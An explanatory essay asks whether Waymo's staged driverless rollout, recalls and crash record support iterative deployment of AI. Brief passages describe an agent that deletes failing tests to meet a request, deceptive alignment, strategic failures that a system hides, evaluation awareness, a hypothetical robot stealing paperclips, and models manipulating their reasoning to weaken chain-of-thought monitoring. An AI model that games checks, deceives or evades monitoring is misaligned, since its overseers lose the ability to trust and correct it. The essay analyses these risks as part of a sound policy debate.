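# Waymo's safety record as evidence for iterative deployment of AI

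## Waymo's driverless service and the idea of iterative deployment

Waymo, an American company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody behind the wheel. Customers order them through a phone app. The service operated in 15 US cities in mid-November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

The company reached that size in stages, changing its software and operating rules when its cars made mistakes on the road. Waymo now reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Some people take this history as evidence that AI developers might be able to make much more powerful systems safe in the same way, by releasing them gradually and correcting what goes wrong. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its version of this strategy iterative deployment.

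### Driverless cars and driver assistance

Many cars on sale today can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves, but the person in the driver's seat has to keep watching the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator that collects crash reports and oversees vehicle recalls, classes these systems as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. It describes the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3, the system drives while a person stays ready to take over. A Level 5 system could drive on any road in any conditions.

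*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) classifies Waymo's system as Level 4. The software does all the driving and needs no person to take over, but it works only within set limits. Regulators call a system at Level 3 or above an automated driving system, and NHTSA tells consumers that they cannot yet buy one, though they can ride in one.

With driver assistance, a crash record reflects the performance of the software and the person together, because the person catches many of the software's errors before they cause crashes. No one in a Waymo has that job, and no one steers the car remotely, according to Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020). Waymo does have a remote assistance operation, however, and in mid-2026 it expanded the help that operation can give a car that strays into a freeway construction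 zone.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) outlines how its driving system works. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and a detailed stored map feed a small number of large machine-learning models, which propose a path. A separate onboard system then checks the path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks it if it violates either or risks a collision. Another AI system, which Waymo calls the Critic, later reviews the millions of miles the fleet drives each week and flags bad driving, which frees engineers to work on the hardest cases. The feedback from road to software is therefore partly automatic and does not depend on passenger complaints or collisions.

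### From a Google project to 15 cities

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. The team aimed to drive ten uninterrupted 100-mile routes in Toyota Priuses, and within months, according to Waymo's published history, it had driven more autonomous miles than anyone before it. Carrying a passenger with no test driver took until 20 October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through the suburbs of Austin, Texas, in a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Waymo (2016) called this the world's first fully self-driven ride when the project became a separate company in December 2016.

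Waymo opened its service to the public in stages. In 2017 it invited residents of metropolitan Phoenix, Arizona, to try its cars, and in 2018 it launched a commercial service there, Waymo One. In the summer of 2019 it began carrying a few hundred of these early riders with no safety driver, under agreements that barred them from discussing their rides publicly (Bloomberg News, *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona*, 2020). Outsiders therefore learned very little from this stage of deployment, though the company could learn from it. On 8 October 2020, five years after Mahan's ride, Waymo opened driverless rides to ordinary Waymo One customers. It reported that day that driverless trips for the early group had made up only 5–10% of its rides in 2020 (Waymo, 2020).

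Waymo followed the same order in San Francisco. It admitted selected testers in 2021, began driverless rides for employees and people from a waiting list in 2022, and opened the service to everyone in 2024. In Los Angeles, it started with employees in 2023 and ended the waiting list in 2024. In January 2023, the company passed one million miles across all its cities with no human behind the wheel, which Waymo (2023) compared to 80 years of driving by an average American.

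Growth since then has been much faster. In November 2025 Waymo served five metropolitan areas and was starting employee-only driverless rides in five more, as Wessling (2025) reported in *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities*. By spring 2026 it was carrying customers in all ten and giving 500,000 paid rides a week, double the number less than a year earlier, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. In early September, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo was gradually opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa to people who had signed up, which brought the count to 14.

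The stages have become shorter. In San Francisco, Waymo took about two years to move from the first waiting-list rides to open access. In San Diego and Tampa, it took six weeks, opening access on 14 October 2026.

Waymo's fleet is also growing. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put it at about 4,000 vehicles in October, with a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027, which Waymo will fund partly with $5 billion in new debt. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that a month later the company recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet.

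Waymo has also had to scale back its freeway service, which it opened to the public in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into a construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

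### Miles, limits and recalls

Waymo bases its safety claims on what it calls rider-only miles. Victor, Kusano and colleagues define these in *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system* as miles on public roads with no human behind the wheel, which excludes test driving with a specialist in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026, the company's safety analysis covered more than 270 million such miles, all in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It does not yet include the cities that opened this year. To judge whether the crash rate is high or low, researchers need a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers crash on comparable roads. They build it from police crash reports and state figures for miles driven.

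A Level 4 car may drive only within its operational design domain, the places, road types, speeds and weather in which the system is approved to operate. NHTSA says an automated driving system keeps control "within the situations that the system is designed to operate in." For example, the domain may include a freeway at night in dry weather but exclude a flooded street.

When something goes wrong, Waymo can therefore change the software or shrink the domain. In April 2026, it shrank the domain because of a defect involving flooded roads. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, Waymo tightened the weather limits and updated the cars' maps while engineers worked on a permanent remedy.

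A software recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that a vehicle's software has a safety defect. The usual remedy is an update that the company sends to the whole fleet. The word "recall" is misleading here because no car has to go back to a workshop, but NHTSA handles it under the same federal law as a recall for faulty brakes. Waymo owns all its taxis, so it has no other owners to notify.

One case shows the sequence from start to finish. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave this chronology:

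- On 11 and 19 April 2026, in six separate events, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. A company safety committee restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve the response to closures.
- On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again.
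- On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles.
- On 16 June the company began sending out new software that was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had the update.

The whole process took eleven weeks from the first event, far less time than a mechanical recall that depends on owners making appointments. But the problem continued, and Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. Days after the California ban, the company filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for failures to obey manual traffic control, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from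 freeways*. Waymo's remedy for the closed lanes, for now, is to keep its cars off freeways.

### Alignment and iterative deployment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, as opposed to making it more capable. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to get a piece of software to pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. The agent may well have been able to fix the software, but it satisfied the wording of the request and defeated the purpose. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* uses "misalignment" for any behaviour out of line with the relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. Its examples range from unwanted side effects of a task to undermining human control.

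Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI systems to real users and applying the lessons from what goes wrong to the next system. OpenAI took this approach with its reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering. It released them for general use and set out to learn from that use how to make them safe. Earlier, it had at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of malicious use. The company changed course because it came to expect AI to advance through a series of steadily more useful systems rather than one sudden leap.

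In a related practice, staged release, a developer first gives a single model to a few users, or limits its powers, and widens access as evidence accumulates. OpenAI lists trusted users and constrained environments among its options for riskier models. Waymo combines staged release with iterative deployment. It has replaced one generation of its driving system with another (the present fleet runs the fifth and sixth) and has introduced each into new territory step by step. OpenAI itself has compared the two industries, naming autonomous vehicles among the fields from which it borrows, although it borrows the use of several layers of defence and not the pace of release.

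### The argument from Waymo to AI

Set out in full, the inference runs as follows.

1. Waymo deployed its driverless cars gradually.
2. It corrected the failures that it found in use.
3. Its cars became safer than human drivers.
4. Advanced AI is similar to driverless cars in the relevant respects.
5. So gradual deployment is a sound route to aligned AI.

The dates above mostly support premise 1, but they don't show why Waymo moved slowly. If regulators forced the pace, the record is evidence for regulation at least as much as for a company's own strategy. Tesla, by contrast, gave its software to ordinary car owners and relied on them to supervise it.

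Premise 2 depends on whether the corrections lasted. The construction-zone failures returned within months of a fleet-wide update, which is a reason to check each correction separately. Premise 3 requires a fair human benchmark, enough miles to support claims about rare, severe crashes, and a comparison with the other companies that put driverless cars on public roads. If several companies used much the same method and only Waymo did well, the method explains less of Waymo's success than it seems to.

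The argument also has a gap between its second and third premises. It assumes that the cars became safe because Waymo corrected them in use. But by the end of 2016, before the public had joined its trials, the company had driven 2 million miles on real roads and, in a single year, a billion in simulation. Victor and colleagues found no reported injuries in the first million rider-only miles. A million miles is too few to settle much, but the result is consistent with Waymo having done a good part of the work of making its cars safe before it let the public in.

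Most of the dispute is about premise 4. A taxi that drives into a closed lane has made an error of competence, and learning to fix such errors may not teach anyone how to fix an AI system with the wrong aims. Adding a suburb to a service area may or may not resemble adding a capability to a model. The public can get used to driverless taxis but may not adapt as well to AI that changes faster.

Waymo could learn from its cars' mistakes because the mistakes were visible and the company survived them. Critics of iterative deployment point to cases where one or both of these conditions would not hold. One is a critical try, an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. Another is a strategic failure, which the system itself conceals or delays because it models how people will respond. Evaluation awareness, meaning an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, can also make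 good behaviour in a test a poor guide to behaviour in use, a problem that does not arise with Waymo's cars.

People who accept all four premises could still disagree about what follows. Supporters of iterative deployment take the conclusion as a reason to deploy AI systems early, so that the learning can start. But Waymo took eleven years to get from its first test routes to a driverless service open to the public in one metropolitan area. A developer who copied that timetable would release AI models far more slowly than any leading company does now.

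## The view that deployment with feedback makes AI safer

OpenAI's case for gradual release starts from its expectation that AI will advance steadily, not from Waymo. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, arrived in a sudden leap instead, developers could learn little about it from today's models and could only rehearse for it by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. With steady progress, each model should resemble the next closely enough that a fault in one warns developers about the next, while the current model is still too weak to do much harm.

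OpenAI had made a similar point in 2023, when it wrote that deploying less powerful versions would minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. This responds to the worry about critical tries, which is that a developer who releases AI only once it is very powerful may get a single attempt. Releasing ten weaker versions first gives the developer ten chances to find out where its methods fail. The argument holds only if weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones.

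### Why testing is not enough

OpenAI also argues that nobody can find all of a model's problems in advance. It does not expect to predict every alignment problem from theory, and it wants to test systems in the real world as well as in the laboratory.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives some good examples of problems that emerged in deployment. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers evidently had not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. The health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in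 validation the tool had relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

More thorough testing could have caught the Sydney problem, since long conversations are easy to simulate. But someone has to think of simulating them, and real users try things developers haven't thought of.

Another argument for gradual deployment is that it gives society time to adapt. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a gradual transition would let people see what was happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes were still fairly low. In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), emphasizes this argument most. He treats iterative deployment as part of resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand what AI makes possible. For instance, as models get better at hacking, he wants people to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure,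 which people can't do if the models stay in the laboratory.

Altman adds that, besides deploying iteratively, OpenAI has to make safe systems and do technical work on alignment. His claim is therefore weaker than the conclusion of the argument from Waymo, that gradual deployment is a route to aligned AI. A society could adapt well to a series of AI systems without anyone learning how to align the next one.

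In 2023, OpenAI defended not finishing safety research before releasing models by saying that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. That is a reason to build capable models, but not necessarily to release them.

### The limits OpenAI sets on its own argument

OpenAI itself qualifies the continuity claim. It is wary of assuming "alignment by default", the idea that current training methods will keep producing well-behaved models. It considers lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones. It also accepts that some models may be too risky for general release. It could limit such a model to trusted users, or keep it in-house and release only the tools or technologies the model develops.

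In the 2023 text, OpenAI said it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. Its examples of harm were empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race. It did not say how much of any of these would prompt that change.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them. So even in OpenAI's view, alignment must at some point come before deployment, and by then developers must have learned what they need to know from weaker systems or in the laboratory.

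These limits began to matter in 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own risk rules. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said the model needed stronger safeguards and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

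OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to release it in October, the Irish Times reported (2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*). The concerns reportedly came from internal testing and involved alignment as well as safety (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*).

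That decision is what one would expect from OpenAI's stated policy. But it also means the company found a serious problem before the public had used the model, which makes public use seem a less essential source of lessons. The tests may have drawn on how earlier models behaved after release, in which case deployment helped find the problem.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has gone further in questioning the pace. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023, with AI increasingly driving its own development. He regards generalisation as the central difficulty in alignment, because smarter models end up in situations less and less like their training, and their developers can't be sure how they will act there.

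OpenAI's main check on this has been chain-of-thought monitoring, or reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on it less and less. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer," and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

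Pachocki still wants to work iteratively, building up evidence that each more capable system is safe. But he predicts large steps from one model to the next, and the larger the step, the less people can learn about the new model from the previous one.

OpenAI has also moved its checks earlier in a model's life, so much of the iteration can now happen before the public sees the model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate protections for three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment once outsiders have access.

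### The dispute over GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI released only a smaller version of GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company feared that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It released the full model months later, and no great wave of misuse followed. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI described the episode as "outsized caution" that came from the old belief in a sudden leap to AGI. Someone who took part in that history has objected to OpenAI's account of it.

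Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, said this was wrong. He said OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He also said that none of this had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

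He worried more about the burden of proof. He thought the new account made concerns look alarmist and implied that a developer should keep shipping unless it had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He praised most of the document but called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems."

OpenAI takes the lack of harm as a sign that the delay was unnecessary, while Brundage sees the delay as a reasonable way to find out whether the danger was real. The outcome can't settle this disagreement, because a cautious release may lead to little harm either when the model is harmless or when it is dangerous but people handle it well.

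In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz sides with Brundage on GPT-2 but supports iterative deployment for current models, given proper precautions. He argues that the point of releasing GPT-2 in stages was to test whether the model was harmless while OpenAI could still turn it off. He thinks iterative deployment can work very well, provided developers use it partly to work out when to stop. He adds that a developer that keeps control of its model, rather than releasing it openly, can responsibly move much faster because it has better options if something goes wrong.

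Altman's 2026 account is closer to Brundage's than the 2025 statement was. He still considers the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but says it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, which he calls "one of the most important things we've figured out."

Brundage's point about the burden of proof still applies. A developer can release a system widely and pull back if there is evidence of harm, or release it narrowly and expand if there is evidence of safety. Both count as iterative deployment. Waymo started narrowly, offering its early rides without a safety driver to a few hundred people.

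Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor are also optimistic about gradual correction, but for a different reason. OpenAI recommends a gradual approach as a policy, while they think circumstances will force one in high-stakes work anyway. They use "normal technology" to mean something like electricity or the internet, which may transform society but does so over decades and leaves people in control.

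Their main example is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows driving in more realistic conditions, which produces better data for improving the software. AlphaZero could lose a million games without hurting anyone, but cars can injure people, so a company has to expand its driving gradually. The loop has therefore taken more than two decades.

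Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same wherever mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is a poor substitute for experience. Regulators often enforce the limit, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

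The limit can loosen once a system has a track record, as Waymo's increasingly rapid launches in new cities suggest. But the company had driven for years before it could expand that quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor use this to answer a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI takes over the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. They argue that an AI would have to prove reliable in less critical work long before anyone gave it that much power. Suppose a robot's owner tells it to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. The owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. They say organisations generally adopt technology in this way, so the outcome doesn't depend on luck.

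The reply is convincing for a system that makes visible mistakes in small tasks. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model, which may be capable of both minor and consequential tasks from the day of its release. Someone might use GPT-6 Astra to draft an email, but the same model can break into well-protected computer systems. The main barrier between the two uses is the developer's safeguards, rather than a long trial period on minor tasks.

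A system might also behave well in small tasks only until it has enough power to behave badly. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they see this as an engineering problem, though an important one, for developers to work on before and throughout deployment. They point out that developers can examine a model's internals, that advances in AI help detect deception as well as commit it, and that defences outside the model, such as secure infrastructure, offer protection when detection fails.

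Deception may well be an engineering problem, but by September 2026 OpenAI's main tool for detecting it, chain-of-thought monitoring, was getting weaker. One reason Pachocki gives in his report is that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. He hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read a network's internal activity, which is the advantage Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

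Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI. They concede that their optimism could fail if a company controlling enough of the world's AI did catastrophic damage before it faced consequences in the market, or if people adopted AI too fast for regulators to intervene in time. When they wrote, they had seen no such rapid adoption in consequential tasks, but they named the speed of adoption as a key thing to watch.

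They also doubt that aligning models can be the main defence against misuse or misalignment. They conclude that people can keep control of AI through audits, access limits and other protections around the model. This is different from claiming that gradual deployment will align AI.

### Who compares AI with Waymo

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly compare AI with self-driving cars, but they do so to address the common fear that competing AI companies will race to cut corners on safety. They cite four developers. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, deployed conservatively and leads on safety. Cruise and Uber had worse safety records and fell behind or left the business. Tesla, which they describe as aggressive, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

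They believe safety helped cause commercial success. This is plausible because people can usually trace a crash to the car, the company's reputation suffers at once, and regulators can revoke its permit. They contrast this with social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a harm and where they think market pressure did too little. But four companies are a small sample. And even if safe companies win customers, the argument from Waymo to alignment depends on a different claim, that deployment made them safe.

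OpenAI borrows only the idea of layered defences from autonomous vehicles, and draws on aviation and nuclear power for rigorous safety cases. Its *Built for broad benefit* discusses cars in general and says they became broadly beneficial because societies built things like seatbelts around them. OpenAI doesn't use any of these comparisons to argue that Waymo's gradual rollout shows how to align AI.

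Waymo presents its ten lessons as lessons about building AI that drives. The first is that a car needs several kinds of sensor. Waymo also rejects relying on a single neural network to turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. It tried this approach and found it insufficient for safety, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

In a piece carried by Advisor Perspectives (2024), the columnist Parmy Olson held Waymo up as an example to AI companies in general, but her lesson was that "a little caution can pay off."

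## The view that Waymo is an argument for slower release

*Slow-and-Steady Waymo Is Winning the Self-Driving Race*, a 2024 column by Dave Lee of Bloomberg that Advisor Perspectives carried, was aimed at "companies rushing forward with artificial intelligence." Lee took Waymo's history as a reason to wait.

Lee first rode in one of Google's cars in 2015 and found the ride boring. The car hesitated at turns most drivers would make and would not drive around small obstacles. The team had decided to build only a fully self-driving car, because its own tests had shown that people stop paying attention when a car does part of the driving. Waymo kept to this plan while investors asked why a company with so much money wasn't far ahead of its rivals. By January 2024 it was ahead, with its cars having driven 7.1 million miles and caused three minor injuries, while Cruise had lost its testing permit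 after one of its cars dragged a woman along the road. Lee wanted Google to remember this as it competed with Microsoft and OpenAI and critics again called it too slow.

Waiting is expensive, though. In Fortune (2024), Pedro Pacheco of the research firm Gartner pointed out that other self-driving companies might be tempted to rush to satisfy their investors, whereas Waymo had a highly profitable sister company, Google. Few AI startups have a sister company like that. Waymo may also have had less choice about its pace than Lee implies, since regulators also influenced it.

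*‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, wants robotaxis to spread in a "slower" and "more deliberate" way than AI has, to avoid a public backlash. Even so, Uber expects to commit more than $10 billion to autonomous vehicles and to expand from 7 cities to as many as 15 by the end of 2026.

### Sixteen years and seven weeks

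Waymo's main milestones, counted from the start of Google's project, look like this:

| Milestone | Date | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Google begins the project | 2009 | – |
| First passenger rides with no test driver | October 2015 | about 6 years |
| Driverless service opens to the public in Phoenix | October 2020 | about 11 years |
| Public service begins on freeways | November 2025 | about 16 years |

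Waymo had been developing its cars for 16 years, yet it paused its freeway service after only about six months. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, counts November's suspension as the second of the year.

AI companies release new models weeks or months apart. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. In 2026, Google released four versions of Gemini Flash, its fast and cheap model, in 106 days, according to Fortune (2026). One of them came three weeks after the previous update (Axios, *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model*, 2026). Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, counted Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026 as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks.

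These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat. The four Gemini 4 models (Hydrogen, Argon, Carbon and Neon) are separate releases within a single generation, and the software developer Simon Willison describes how Google sells them for different jobs at different prices. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) plotted the release dates of five AI labs and found that two were speeding up and three were not.

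AI companies also hold models back. Google's chief executive had promised the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026, but Google still hadn't released it in early September. Meta's chief AI officer wrote "gemini who?" on X, and industry insiders asked whether Google could still catch up, whereas Lee would presumably have asked whether the model was ready.

Comparing Waymo's milestones with model releases is also problematic. Waymo updates its cars' software all the time, through what Waymo (2025) calls "regular software releases," and a new Flash model is probably closer to one of those than to the start of freeway service. The closest AI equivalent to freeway service would be giving a model a new power, such as letting it spend a user's money, and AI companies have done that quickly too.

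Waymo also spent some of its 16 years waiting for better technology. Google started the project well before the deep-learning boom of the 2010s. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told the venture capital firm a16z that today's AI has "nothing in common" with what the field had in 2007 or 2009. An equally careful company starting now might need much less time. Waymo says there is no shortcut, but Axios points out that this position suits a company whose main advantage is its head start.

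Alphabet owns both Waymo, which releases its technology slowly, and Google DeepMind, which releases quickly. The obvious explanation for the difference is that a self-driving car's mistakes can do more harm. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that physical AI has no refresh button and that a company has to live with the consequences. A chatbot's user can usually ask again after a bad answer, but someone using an AI agent that sends emails or changes a company's software may not be able to undo what it did.

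### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled riding around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. The car drove perfectly and he thought the technology was very close, but the remaining work took years.

Karpathy calls what happened in those years a "march of nines." A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. Each nine cuts failures to a tenth, and Karpathy's rule of thumb is that each takes the same amount of work. The first nine is enough for an impressive demonstration. Going from 90% to 99.99% takes three times as much work as reaching 90% did, although it raises the success rate by less than ten percentage points. He guesses that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years,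 or roughly two years for each.

The rule may be too generous, because errors also get harder to find. Understanding AI's *On self driving, Waymo is playing chess while Tesla plays checkers* compares two error rates. If the software makes a mistake every 50 miles, a safety driver may see several in a day. If it makes one every 5,000 miles, an improvement of two nines, the driver may be paid for weeks of driving to find a single mistake, so each one costs a hundred times as much to find.

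Waymo could not afford to keep safety drivers in its cars until it had proved the cars safer than human drivers. So it took the safety drivers out, gave the cars remote help, and made them extremely cautious by default. A car that could not determine whether it was safe to proceed would slow to a stop and signal for help.

Freeways took longer partly because a car that needs help can't easily stop and wait in traffic moving at 70 miles per hour. Waymo had tested on freeways with safety drivers for more than a decade before it carried the public there, according to Understanding AI. Even so, it had not solved the problem of closed lanes. The three November incidents came days after a software update meant to prevent them, as Wilkins reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). Long testing evidently doesn't guarantee that a company has found every fault, or that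 it can fix the ones it knows about.

The march of nines therefore supports both sides. It explains why a good demonstration is weak evidence of readiness, which is Lee's point. It also explains why a company can't finish developing a system in testing. In *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, strangecosmos quotes Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, as saying that things a driver might meet once in a lifetime happen to Waymo's fleet every week or month. The company needs a large fleet to encounter them.

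Waymo reached the early nines of reliability with an employee ready to take the wheel, and left only the later ones for when passengers were aboard. AI companies, by contrast, often release a model while it still makes frequent mistakes and let users find them. That is reasonable for a model that suggests recipes. Karpathy thinks it is also fine for "vibe coding", where someone accepts whatever program the AI writes and sees if it works. He puts serious software in the same class as driving, because one mistake could leak hundreds of millions of people's Social Security numbers.

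Patel raised several objections to applying the comparison to AI. He argued that developers spent much of the decade teaching cars to perceive the world and apply some common sense, which today's models can already do. Deploying AI in a new field might then be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy only partly agreed, because language models still have many gaps. Patel also argued that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy readily agreed and said that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world.

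Karpathy was predicting how long useful AI will take to spread, not how slowly companies should release it. If he is right, unreliable models will be slow to take over important work because customers won't trust them with it. Lee worries about companies that release unreliable models anyway.

### Time, observations and repairs

The strongest reply to the comparison of timetables is that companies learn from experience, and one company can gain far more of it in a year than another. Waymo gave about 14 million rides in 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo Accelerates*. At its 2026 rate of 500,000 rides a week, it would need about 38 years to give a billion. A chatbot with a billion weekly users has at least a billion conversations every week.

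Rides and conversations aren't equivalent. A single ride involves thousands of decisions, and the car's sensors record all of it. Waymo also gets much of its experience in simulation, and says its automated Critic examines tens of billions of simulated miles as well as the real ones. The company can rerun the same near miss repeatedly with small changes, which it couldn't do in real traffic.

More importantly, Waymo can usually tell when something has gone wrong, such as when a car hits something or drives between cones into a closed lane. When a chatbot gives someone wrong advice about a medicine, the user may thank it and never learn of the mistake. Users who do find out may not tell the developer. So a billion conversations can contain many failures that nobody counts.

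Some failures also take time to appear, however many people use the system. If an AI model writes a subtle security flaw into a company's software, attackers may not find it for a year. The harm to a teenager who comes to depend on a chatbot for companionship may build up over months. The argument for slower release is strongest for failures like these.

Understanding and fixing a fault also takes time. Waymo's first freeway recall took eleven weeks from the first incident to the last updated car. In the summer of 2026, Google was releasing about one Flash model a month. At that rate, an AI developer that took eleven weeks to trace a fault would be correcting a model it had already replaced twice.

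Replacing a model with a new one isn't always bad. The new model may correct the old one's faults, since the developer can train it on the old one's mistakes, and a company that releases often can get such corrections to users sooner. But if the new model differs a lot from the old one, a fault may come back in a different form, and the developer may have to start again.

Waymo has a milder version of this problem. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the company's software and vehicles change so constantly that it is hard to draw definite conclusions from its safety record. Earlier versions may have driven many of the recorded miles.

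Waymo is also becoming a weaker example of slow release. Axios' *Waymo speeds across America* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the company was preparing for service in at least 20 cities. In some places it can now go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for.

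A larger fleet will meet more unusual situations even if each car drives as well as before, so a rise in the number of failures does not by itself show that Waymo was safer when it expanded slowly. Showing that would require evidence that failures had grown faster than miles driven.

If the cars are as safe as Waymo reports, delaying their release also harms people. An essay on a16z takes up an argument by Jonathan Slotkin, a doctor, who compared Waymo's record to a medical trial. When a drug works overwhelmingly well, researchers stop the trial early because it would be wrong to keep giving patients a placebo. On this view, human driving is the placebo, and holding back the cars leads to deaths that could have been prevented.

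The comparison is a good argument for expanding a service that has already shown its benefit, but a weaker one for having launched it sooner, because researchers stop a trial early only after it has produced the evidence. In 2017 nobody had millions of driverless miles to show that Waymo's cars would save lives. Developers usually lack comparable evidence about a new AI model when they release it.

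A developer could act on this without copying Waymo's timeline by delaying each release until it had traced the serious faults in the previous one. A month might be plenty for a model that only drafts emails. It would probably be far too short for an agent with access to a hospital's records, even one with a billion users, because its failures may be rare and take a long time to discover.

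## The view that iteration fails when errors are irreversible, hidden or strategic

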